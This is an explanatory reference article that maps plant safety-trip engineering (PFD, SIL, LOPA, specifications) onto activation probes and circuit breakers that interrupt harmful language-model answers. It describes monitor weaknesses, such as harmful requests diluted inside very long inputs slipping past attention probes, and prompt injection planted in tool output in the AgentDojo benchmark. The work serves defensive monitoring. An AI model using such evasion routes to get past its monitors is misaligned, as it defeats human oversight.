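# Designing internal-state trips for language models with the reliability practice of safety instrumented systems

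## What a safety trip is and what it means to read a model's internal state

A safety trip is an automatic action that brings a system to a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit. Oil platforms, chemical works and power stations have relied on trips for decades, and their engineers have developed methods for specifying and testing trips and for keeping them separate from the equipment they protect. Some language models now have comparable mechanisms, which work on the numbers inside the model rather than on its text and interrupt a harmful answer while the model is still producing it. How far the plant engineers' methods can guide the design of these mechanisms is an open question.

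### One trip, from sensor to valve

On an offshore platform, a control system normally keeps the pressure in a tank steady by adjusting valves and pumps. Occasionally the pressure climbs because a disturbance is too large or too sudden for the system to correct, or because the system itself breaks down.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes what happens next. A pressure transmitter that serves only the trip sends its reading to a logic solver, typically a small industrial computer. The logic solver compares the reading with a limit called "high high", which is above the "high" level where an operator gets an alarm. Once the reading passes high high, the logic solver switches off a signal to a solenoid valve, which changes position so that the shut-off valve closes.

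A safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of the sensors, logic and final elements that carry out trips. A final element is the part that acts, here the shut-off valve. One SIS usually carries out many trips through a shared logic solver. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) describes a medium-sized power plant where a single program handled 34 trips.

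The SIS is kept separate from the ordinary control system because a fault in shared equipment could disable both. If both relied on the same transmitter and it stuck at a low reading, the controller would let the pressure rise and the trip would not activate. Lundteigen's rule is that independent systems need their own sensors, logic solvers and final elements. Plants do make exceptions, such as letting two shutdown systems share a valve if each has its own solenoid to close it. Railway signalling has no control system separate from the safety system, because a failure of normal operation can be dangerous at once.

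Designers also deliberately make the valve close when the signal switches *off*. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), an account of protection at a particle accelerator, gives the usual name for this, "de-energize-to-trip". If the cable breaks or the power fails, the signal disappears and a spring closes the valve, just as if the pressure had been too high. Similarly, a good transmitter that detects a fault in itself forces its output outside the valid range. The drawback is that a broken cable sometimes stops the plant.

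### Demands, failures and the four levels

A demand is an occasion when the trip should act. The safe state is the condition the trip must bring about, in which the hazard cannot develop. For the tank, the safe state is a closed valve. For the gas-fired boiler that Jahanian and colleagues analyse, it is no gas to the main or ignition burner. But stopping is not always safe. Lundteigen's examples include a nuclear plant, which must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft, which must keep flying to the nearest suitable airport.

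A trip can fail in two ways. A dangerous failure leaves it unable to act on a demand. For example, a valve may have seized open without anyone noticing, because it is supposed to be open nearly all the time. A false trip, which plant engineers call a spurious trip, is a trip without a demand. False trips are obvious and mostly just expensive, but they can also do harm, as when an airbag goes off during normal driving.

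The standard measure of the first problem is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD: the chance that the trip does not act when a demand arrives. Since a failure in any of the three parts defeats the trip, engineers add them up:

PFD of the trip = PFD of the sensors + PFD of the logic solver + PFD of the final elements

For a single component with hidden failures, Jahanian and colleagues give the average PFD as λτ/2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and τ is the length of time the average covers. For a regularly tested component, τ is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden failure can begin at any point in the interval, so a component that fails is not working for half the interval on average. One of their boiler sensors has 50 such failures per billion hours and an interval of two years, or 17,520 hours, so its average PFD is about 0.0004.

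Suppose a hypothetical trip combines that sensor with a logic solver at 0.0001 and a valve at 0.008. The total is 0.0085, nearly all of it from the valve, so a sensor ten times better would hardly change the total.

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts trips into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. These are the bands for low-demand use, with the last column simply restating the figures:

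| SIL | PFD in low-demand use | Share of demands the trip fails to meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | from 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 |

The imaginary trip's PFD falls in the SIL 2 band. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes in its guidance on control systems that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about once in ten demands, which is just outside SIL 1, the weakest band. A single trip in a process plant usually has to meet only SIL 1 or 2, and other layers provide the rest of the protection. Railway signalling has to reach SIL 4 because there is no other layer of protection if it fails.

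"Low-demand" here means no more than one demand a year on average. Above that rate, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD.

### What there is to measure inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers using arithmetic. After the last layer, the model turns the activations into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

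A model produces a separate list of activations for every layer and every token, so a trip has plenty to measure. It also has a brief moment to act, because the activations for one token exist before the next token does.

The activations are a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them that the model is explaining how to break into a server. A probe is a small statistical classifier that reads the activations and returns a score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built probes at Google DeepMind. They ran prompts already labelled harmful or harmless through the model, collected the activations at one layer near the middle, and fitted a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores each new prompt, and a score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead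 of the normal reply. The company has deployed probes informed by this work in the public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive partly because they add little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

The simplest version is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper, gives this formula.

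In a toy example with invented numbers, the model has only three activations per token. The probe's weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, its constant is −1, and the threshold is 0.8.

- At one token the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and the score is 0.67. The model carries on.
- At the next token the first activation has risen to 4. The total is now 3.1 and the score 0.96. The trip acts.

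We can check whether 0.8 was a sensible threshold by running the toy probe on 100 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones. If it flags 93 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, its true-positive rate is 93% and its false-positive rate is 5%. It misses the other 7% of harmful exchanges. This miss rate is the fraction of demands that a working trip fails to recognise. If we raise the threshold to 0.95, both counts can only stay the same or fall, perhaps to 80 and 4, which means fewer false trips but more misses. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both at once; that requires a better probe.

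Real results look similar but need qualification. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe of about 350,000 parameters for a large model called Beam. It scores every token and raises a flag at the first score over the threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. These rates don't describe everyday traffic, because one is per conversation and the other per passage, and the researchers chose difficult harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran a trial on everyday traffic with a system that combines probes with a larger classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. False trips therefore made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. The true-positive rate is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

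### Two kinds of internal interrupt

A probe on its own stops nothing. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes open-source software that supplies the missing parts, and it is the closest match to a plant trip among recent systems. The software copies the activations from chosen layers and tokens as the model runs. It hands them to whatever probe the operator has provided, and the probe returns one of three signals: continue, flag or abort. On "abort" the software ends the request. The correspondence is easy to lay out:

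| Part of the trip | In the plant | Around the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pressure transmitter | Software that copies out the activations |
| Logic solver | Industrial computer with a "high high" limit | Probe and threshold |
| Final element | Solenoid and shut-off valve | Component that ends the request |

The guarded model is the language model whose behaviour the trip is meant to interrupt. The probe arguably belongs to the sensor, because it turns raw numbers into a meaningful quantity. The logic solver then only compares that quantity with the threshold. Where the probe is placed matters mainly when someone needs to identify which part has failed.

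Khatri's software also has a counterpart to the spring in the valve. The operator can choose whether a request continues (fails open) or ends (fails closed) if the probe crashes or takes too long. But a spring closes a valve without anyone's help, while the software fails closed only if someone has configured it to and the surrounding program is still running.

The other kind of interrupt is trained into the model itself and has no separate reader. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a method called representation rerouting. It trains the weights so that when the model starts on a harmful answer, its internal representations move away from those it would need to finish the answer. The output then becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal. They call the resulting model "intrinsically safer", and it needs no extra computation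 when it runs.

The vocabulary here is inconsistent. Zou and colleagues use "circuit breaking" for a family of techniques that either monitor or remap representations, though the one they built remaps. In Khatri's software, a "circuit breaker" is a rule for handling a probe that keeps timing out.

The two kinds differ greatly for a safety engineer, because a separate reader has a score to record, a threshold to adjust and a stop command to test separately, while rerouting has none of these. The closest equivalent to rerouting in a plant is probably a tank with walls thick enough for any pressure the process can produce, which needs no trip. An engineer can calculate the strength of a wall, but there is no such calculation for how reliably a model's output will become incoherent when it has been trained to do so.

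### Why safety engineers want layers around AI

One reason to layer safeguards is that single safeguards are unreliable. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that traditional safety engineering may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while tests of language models report that tens of percent of attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. They add that the meaning of such a figure depends on where the model is used. Still, no plausible improvement to one safeguard would close a gap of that size. Several safeguards might, if an accident requires all of them to fail and they do not all fail for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues worry about the second condition because two "different" models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. They want a hierarchy of controls for general-purpose AI, and say that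 developing one still needs research.

The York group also distinguishes intrinsic risk controls, which are part of the model, from extrinsic ones, which act on it from outside, and it prefers extrinsic controls where they are possible. Rerouting is intrinsic by this definition. A separate trip is extrinsic, though less clearly so than a valve on a pipe, because everything it measures comes from inside the model it acts on.

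This preference can be reconciled with plant practice, even though under HSE's guidance designers still have to consider inherent safety, such as the thick-walled tank, when they have a high-integrity trip. Inherent safety is valuable in a plant because engineers can understand and check it. At present, a simple mechanism outside a language model is easier to check than a property spread across billions of weights.

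Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, also recommend layered defences, with several dissimilar filters on a model's inputs and outputs and a fail-safe design that hands over to a human when something looks wrong. But they would not use probabilistic risk analysis, which needs a list of the things that can go wrong and a frequency for each. They think the list cannot be completed for language models, especially when an attacker is adapting to the defences, though they allow that this may change as data accumulate.

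### An analogy without a standard

No published standard appears to map a plant trip onto a trip that guards a language model. The nearest documents cover AI that helps guard a plant, rather than AI that itself needs guarding. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) discusses ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI inside safety functions, where a trained model takes over part of the logic solver's job and a supervisor can switch to a simpler backup. Its warning that existing functional safety standards do not cover phases such as data preparation, training and watching for drift in the inputs is still relevant to the probe, which is itself a trained component.

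The mapping is an analogy, and each part of it needs its own test. The final element carries over fairly well, because a command that ends a request either works or does not. The formula λτ/2 carries over less well, because it describes parts that break at random times. Software does not wear out, as Carrone points out, and all of its faults are systematic, meaning they were in the specification or design from the start. A probe that cannot recognise a certain kind of harmful request has never worked for such requests, so no failure rate describes this fault.

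HSE's guidance divides the integrity of a safety system into performance, meaning whether the system can do its job under all relevant conditions, and availability, meaning whether it is ready when the demand comes. PFD usually expresses availability. A probe's miss rate is a matter of performance, while the fraction of time the trip is out of action, its unavailability, is a matter of availability. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built misses 6.9% of harmful passages. This does not make it a SIL 1 trip, although 0.069 lies inside the SIL 1 band, because the figure leaves out every occasion on which the probe is not running and would change with a different set of harmful passages. A widely used model is also likely to meet far more than one demand a year, in which case the low-demand table does not apply.

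## Deciding what the trip must do and how reliable it must be

Plant engineers decide how reliable a trip must be before they choose any of its parts. The required reliability depends on how often the hazard arises, how much the other safeguards reduce it and how many accidents the owner will tolerate. The engineers record the result in a specification that everyone who designs, tests or operates the trip works from. Both steps suit a language model's trip reasonably well, although these inputs are much harder to find.

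### Layer of protection analysis

The usual way to get the figure is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. An analyst takes one accident at a time, works out how often it would happen without the trip, and compares that with the frequency the owner can accept. For the pressurised tank, with invented numbers, the steps are:

1. Estimate how often the initiating event happens. The pressure controller fails about once in five years, or 0.2 times a year.
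2. Give credit for each independent protection layer, meaning a safeguard that works whether or not the initiating event or another safeguard's failure has occurred. An operator who hears a separate alarm fails to act one time in ten, and a relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred.
3. Multiply. 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so without a trip the tank would burst about once in 5,000 years.
4. Set the tolerable frequency. The owner accepts 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.
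5. Divide. 0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.05. The trip may fail on one demand in twenty, which is in the SIL 1 band.

If a second kind of fault can also burst the tank, its frequency adds to the first, so the trip needs a smaller PFD. Analysts can treat initiating events singly or together. Chambers compares the two approaches and calls the choice a common issue in the process industry. Real analyses are also much longer than five lines. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the Buncefield depot explosion of 2005, has an appendix of more than 40 pages on applying LOPA to the overflow of one kind of tank.

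The method is easy to abuse because every extra layer divides the answer by ten or more, so IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for trips in the process industry, limits the credit analysts can claim. The first edition (IEC, 2003) did not let them assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If that system doubled as a protection layer, they had to divide by less than ten, partly because the same system may have started the event. Designers also had to check whether one cause could defeat two layers, such as material that plugs both the relief valve and the trip's sensor. The consultancy Kenexis describes a similar cap of ten and a similar check for shared causes in its clause-by-clause podcast on the current edition.

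A language model's training to refuse harmful requests plays roughly the role of the control system. It prevents most trouble in normal operation, and its failures create the demands on the trip. By analogy, an analyst should hesitate to credit it with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten. If the initiating events include only requests that the model would have answered, the analyst must not credit the training again, because that would count its refusals twice.

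### How often the trip has to act

The PFD bands for low-demand use apply only up to one demand a year. Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, explains the boundary by asking whether a test or a demand is likely to reveal a failed trip first. If a plant tests the trip every year and needs it every ten years, a test will probably reveal the failure in time. With those intervals swapped, a demand will reveal it, and the accident happens. In high-demand use, the chance of failure at a random moment therefore matters less than how often the trip breaks, so engineers count dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 in this mode means a rate from 0.000001 to below 0.00001, and each further level is ten times stricter. In a third mode, continuous operation, the failure causes the accident by itself, as with an aircraft's rudder controller.

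Marszal considers the one-year line technically wrong, because it assumes a test about once a year. A plant that runs ten batches a day and tests the trip before each one will nearly always find a failure by testing, even if demands come a little more than once a year. The definition in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, partly allows for this by also requiring that demands in low-demand use come no more than twice as often as proof tests.

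A public chatbot's trip is in high-demand use by the standard definition, because its demands come from many users rather than from failing equipment. If one conversation in 100,000 is a harmful attempt that the model would go along with, a service with a million conversations a day has ten demands a day, or 3,650 between annual tests.

But engineers can test software much more often than they can test a valve. If they send a known harmful prompt through the trip every minute, there are 144 tests for each demand. By Marszal's reasoning, a crashed probe is then a low-demand problem, regardless of the calendar definition. The test does not help with harmful requests that a working probe fails to recognise.

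### Two ways to fail a demand

Plant calculations do not include that second kind of failure. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) compares four methods of calculating PFD. In all four, PFD is the average unavailability due to random hardware failures, calculated from failure rates, shared failures, test intervals and repair times. This is reasonable for a pressure transmitter, which reads a high pressure as high if it is working at all.

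A probe needs another term. The following split is this reference's own and is not established practice in either field. If U is the trip's unavailability and m is its miss rate, then

PFD = U + (1 − U)m

The trip is out of action for a fraction U of the time, and every demand gets through during those outages. The rest of the time, only a fraction m of demands gets through. The formula assumes that demands are no more common during outages than at other times, which could be wrong if attackers notice an outage.

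Suppose the trip faces ten demands a day and has a miss rate of 0.059, which is in the range of published probes. It would let through about 215 harmful answers a year (3,650 × 0.059), not counting outages. The table includes outages; an unavailability of 0.001 means the trip is down for almost nine hours a year.

| Case | U | m | PFD | Harmful answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outages | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 215 |
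| Nine hours of outages | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 219 |
| Ten times the outages | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 250 |
| Nine hours of outages, half the misses | 0.001 | 0.0295 | 0.030 | 111 |

Most of the failures are misses, so improving uptime helps little until the probe improves. If the owner will tolerate 36.5 harmful answers a year, the PFD has to be 36.5 ÷ 3,650 = 0.01. With nine hours of outages, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.009, less than a sixth of its present value.

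The alternative is to add a second layer. To cut the number of harmful answers that get through from 219 to the target of 36.5, it can miss at most one in six of those that get past the first layer. This is a looser requirement than the one-in-ten failure rate that plants assume for an operator. But the cases that the first layer misses may also be the hardest for the second to catch. If the second layer misses one in six of all harmful requests but half of those that the probe misses, about 110 answers get through, three times the target. IEC allows the same kind of multiplication in a plant, for example using a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together in place of SIL 3, but this also depends on the two systems failing independently.

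### Why 0.06 is not SIL 1

The example trip's 0.06 falls in the SIL 1 range only in the low-demand table. If each harmful answer counts as a dangerous failure, 219 a year is 0.025 an hour, about 2,500 times the SIL 1 limit on the high-demand scale. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, did a similar conversion for image classifiers. At ten images a second, a classifier would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in a thousand hours, the least strict rate in Lohn's list of aviation levels. Classifiers have improved since then, but frequent use still raises the number of failures per hour.

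As well as a number, a SIL is a set of requirements that Kenexis says includes fault tolerance, meaning spare components that keep the function working when one fails. It also covers systematic failures, such as a probe's misses. According to the standard, many of these can't be quantified accurately, so it relies on reviews, audits and assessments to control them. A miss rate from a test set is an estimate of systematic failure, so it needs its own supporting evidence from validation.

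The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 had a more direct obstacle. It allowed a plant to use a general-purpose logic solver for SIL 2 based on a good record, but one condition was that the system did not use artificial intelligence. The term "SIL certificate" is also imprecise. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 does not require third-party certification, and engineers use "certified" as shorthand for equipment built to IEC 61508.

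### What goes into the specification

The reliability target is only one entry in the safety requirements specification. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 lists 27 items, and the current one has 29, having added a list of devices and instructions for carrying out proof tests. Arranged by subject, which is not the standard's own order, they are:

- every safety function, the safe state for each, any safe states that create a new hazard when they coincide, and the sources and rate of demand;
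- the SIL and mode of operation, the highest acceptable rate of false trips, and requirements for dealing with common-cause failures;
- the input and output devices, the measurements and their trip points, the logic that connects inputs to outputs, and the software requirements;
- the output actions and what counts as success, the response time, whether the trip acts on gaining or losing power, manual shutdown, reset, and combinations of outputs to avoid;
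- the ways the system can fail and the response to each, the action to take when it detects a fault, and a feasible repair time;
- the proof-test intervals and how to carry out the tests;
- start-up and restart, connections to other systems and to operators, the plant's operating modes, its normal and abnormal procedures, and bypasses;
- environmental extremes, and any function that must survive a major accident, such as a valve that has to work during a fire.

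The standard requires all this to be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible. Marszal, on the Kenexis podcast, thinks most specifications fail because people treat the list as a questionnaire and fill it in again for every trip. A valve that serves seven trips then has seven descriptions, which soon become inconsistent. He would write general requirements once, give each device a data sheet, and show the logic in a cause-and-effect diagram. He would also leave out the demand rate, although the standard requires it, and refer readers to the hazard analysis. His objection concerns documents for equipment suppliers. For a language model, the demand rate probably deserves a prominent place because it is very uncertain and much depends on it.

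### Gao's eight fields

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes an "Operational Validity Contract", eight fields that researchers should specify before they claim that a probe's score makes a usable alarm. One of Gao's applications is AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. Text planted in a tool's output instructs the model to do something its user never requested, and the probe has to predict whether the model will comply.

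| Field | What it fixes | Gao's entry for AgentDojo | Nearest plant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | The model carries out the planted instruction | Safety function and its hazard |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at that moment | The visible history up to the planted text | None |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task and the frozen model | None |
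| Timing | When the probe reads the activations | The model's first request after the planted text | Response time |
| Unit | What counts as one occasion for an alarm | Ten attempts at the same case | Demand and false-trip rates |
| Comparator | The rival monitor to beat | Word statistics, tool data and forecasts by a larger model | None |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Harmless cases kept separate from training | Trip point |
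| Cost | Delay, computing, review work and the harm of intervening | False alarms against correct ones; cost of intervening not measured | False-trip rate, in part |

The three fields without a plant counterpart exist because a probe is a trained component. It may have memorised its training examples, or it may add nothing to a simple text filter. Engineers don't have to rule out similar problems with a pressure transmitter.

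The same rate can describe very different trips depending on whether it is per step or per task, and the unit is easy to overlook. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, a task with ten harmless steps has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false alarm.

Gao also separates three claims that need progressively more evidence: the activations contain the relevant information, the probe outperforms a capable alternative, and the threshold works as an alarm policy. Only the third is close to what a trip requires, and the evidence did not support it in any of Gao's four test settings.

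The contract omits nearly everything that happens after the alarm, including the safe state, reset, bypass, repair time and response to a failed probe. Gao does not present it as a safety case or as permission to deploy. A specification for a guarded model's trip needs the plant list to cover the machinery and the contract to cover the probe.

### A specimen for cyber misuse

The specimen below combines the two for a single trip. The figures are illustrative and continue the worked example.

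| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The model gives a user working help to break into a computer system without the owner's permission |
| Demand | One conversation in which the model would give such help if nothing stopped it |
| Assumed demand rate | 10 a day from all public access, reviewed monthly; high-demand use |
| Tolerable rate | 36.5 harmful answers a year after all layers |
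| Reliability | U at most 0.001 and m at most 0.059, so PFD at most 0.06; a second layer must stop five in six of what remains |
| Measurement | Activations at one named layer for every token, with the versions of probe and model recorded |
| Trip point | A threshold set on harmless conversations kept out of training, and fixed before the final test |
| Comparator | A text classifier that sees the same conversation up to the same token |
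| Safe state | No more of the answer reaches the user and no tool runs on the conversation's behalf |
| Response time | Before the service releases the token that crossed the threshold |
| False trips | At most 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations |
| Fault in the trip | Stop current answers; after one minute, resume without tools and decline all computer-security requests |
| Reset | Only a human reviewer can reopen the conversation |
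| Bypass | One named engineer, for one hour at most; the time counts towards U |
| Manual stop | Duty staff can end any conversation without using the probe |
| Proof test | A known harmful prompt every minute, and a full test after any change to the probe or model |

The safe state is deliberately narrow and requires only that the model stop answering. Kenexis advises engineers to include only the fewest actions sufficient to prevent the accident. In a furnace trip, closing the two fuel valves prevents an explosion. Opening the vent between them is part of an orderly shutdown, so its failures don't belong in the PFD. Alerting a reviewer and suspending the account are useful, but the answer stops even if they fail, so their failures don't belong in the language model trip's PFD either.

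The entry for faults follows a refinery example. In a Claus reactor, which recovers sulphur from waste gas, too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a trip stops the process if the temperature climbs. If the temperature sensor itself fails, shutting down could halt the whole refinery, while continuing puts the catalyst at risk. Kenexis describes a compromise, which is to shut off the extra oxygen and run on air until someone repairs the sensor. Running a chatbot without tools or security advice is a similar compromise, although its refusals would then depend on the guarded model or another filter. The specification would have to state which.

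### Where the inputs come from

Two people may well disagree on whether an answer is "working help to break into a computer system", whereas two engineers with a gauge will agree on whether a tank is above its pressure limit. The same explanation of a software flaw is useful both for repairing it and for exploiting it. The specimen's definition also depends on the owner's permission, which may not show in the conversation or the activations. The miss rate therefore depends partly on who labels the test conversations. AgentDojo avoids this problem because its designers wrote the planted instructions and can check whether the model carried them out.

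Kenexis stresses that a safety function in IEC 61511 always refers to one specific hazardous event. Defining a trip just as narrowly helps, because a trip against "harmful content" in general would have no single probability of failure on demand (PFD). Fraud and break-ins have their own demand rates, and the probe would miss a different fraction of each.

The demand rate is also hard to observe because nobody records the demands that the trip misses. Suppose reviewers confirm 3,431 correct trips in a year. If the PFD is 0.06, there were 3,650 demands and the trip missed 219. If the PFD is 0.2 because real requests differ from the test set, there were 4,289 demands and the trip missed 858. The records look the same in both cases. Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations, but if one in 100,000 contains a harmful attempt, they would have to read 100,000 on average to find one.

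The rate is also unstable, because harmful requests may increase after a publicised success, whereas publicity does not make valves fail more often. According to Kenexis, the plant standard has also required an assessment of deliberate attacks since 2016, so process engineers now have to consider this problem too. LOPA still needs a frequency, and for a language model it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several.

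The tolerable rate remains to be set. IEC mentions a principle accepted in many countries, which is to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is disproportionate to the reduction. Applying it requires some idea of the damage. Most of the 36.5 answers a year in the example may lead to no damage. If one in a thousand leads to a break-in that would not otherwise have happened, there is one such break-in about every 27 years. If one in ten does, there are between three and four a year. The target looks strict in the first case and lax in the second, and we cannot tell from the trip's own records which case is true.

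Sometimes the tolerable rate will be lower than any trip can achieve. When a plant analysis calls for SIL 4, IEC tells designers to consider making the process inherently safer or adding other layers, because such a trip is so difficult to build and maintain. Developers of a guarded model can similarly remove the dangerous capability or restrict who can use it, which reduces the number of demands on the trip.

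## Detecting danger from activations

In the specimen specification, the trip measures activations at one named layer for every token. A designer still has to choose how to combine the scores of successive tokens, which examples to train the probe on and where to set the threshold, and may decide to use more than one layer. Published probes differ on all these points, and some of the choices greatly change the miss rate.

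### A linear probe, from layers to threshold

Cunningham and colleagues built a linear probe at Anthropic to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It makes a good base case because most other designs change only one or two of its parts.

This probe reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one list called ψ. When the researchers restricted it to fewer layers, more attacks got through. Reading every layer still takes little compute. For their example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, they count 46 layers of 4,096 activations, so ψ would have 188,416 entries. Scoring one token would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while running even a small separate language model on it would take roughly 8 billion. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*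 (2025) that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

The score uses the same formula as the toy probe with three activations. In compact notation it is

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here Wᵀψ is the weighted sum of the activations and b is the constant. Engineers call the total, Wᵀψ + b, the logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

Sometimes a single token has a high logit for no good reason, and a trip that acted on it would cut off a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose 15 of them have a logit of −2 and one has 3.1. The odd token alone would score 0.96, but the average logit is −1.7, which gives a score of 0.16. When the probe is in service, it uses a moving average instead:

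new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous average

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the average respond faster but smooths it less. This version stores only the previous average, whereas the window stores the last 16 logits.

Training is harder than scoring because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same chemistry question, and only one might go on to give a recipe for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for that question towards 1 in the exchange with the recipe and towards 0 in the other, and the probe would settle on 0.5, although the question is harmless in both.

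Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and each token's share of it depends on the token's smoothed logit z:

weight of token t = exp(z_t/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest logit, and a very large τ weights all tokens nearly equally. The paper uses τ = 1. The table shows the calculation for an invented three-token exchange, using the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions.

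| Smoothed logit | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.047 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weighted total | | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| Plain average | | 1.50 | 0.83 |

If the exchange is harmful, scoring the first two tokens as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. If the exchange is harmless, the one confident mistake adds more than twice as much to the loss as it would in a plain average, which is useful because a single high score is enough to stop an answer. In the researchers' comparison, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

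Finally, the probe needs a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. At that threshold, the probe stopped almost as many recorded attacks as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This suggests that the probe partly detects a conversation's subject rather than its danger.

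### Attention, and the trouble with long inputs

The moving average treats every token alike. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small neural network first condenses each token's activations into a shorter list, y. The probe then multiplies y by two learned lists. The query q measures how relevant the token is, and the value v measures how harmful. The score is an average of the values, weighted by relevance:

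score = sum of exp(q·y) × (v·y) ÷ sum of exp(q·y)

The probe can repeat this with several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up the results. It can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator, so it doesn't have to start again at each new token.

But a weighted average can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have a relevance of 100 and a value of 4, while every other token has a relevance of 1 and a value of −2. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the score before conversion is 2.0, which clearly indicates harm. In an input of 100,000 tokens, it is −1.9, although the harmful passage is the same.

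This happened in the Gemini study, which used probes to detect requests for help with hacking. The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with whole codebases. The attention probe missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones, and plain averaging did worse.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
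|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

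The most direct remedy is to train on long inputs. This works, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the inputs' activations do not fit in the chips' memory.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe therefore replaces each head's weighted average with the single highest value in the input. Harmless text can't lower this maximum, so the probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But one harmless token with a misleadingly high value can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million has such a value, independently of the others, an input of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

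The compromise they selected calculates an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single misleading token and prevents text outside the run from diluting a harmful passage. Ten tokens can be enough to judge a request because the guarded model has already processed everything before them, so their activations can carry information from much earlier in the text. An automated search, in which a system called AlphaEvolve rewrote the probe's code, found another design that did about equally well.

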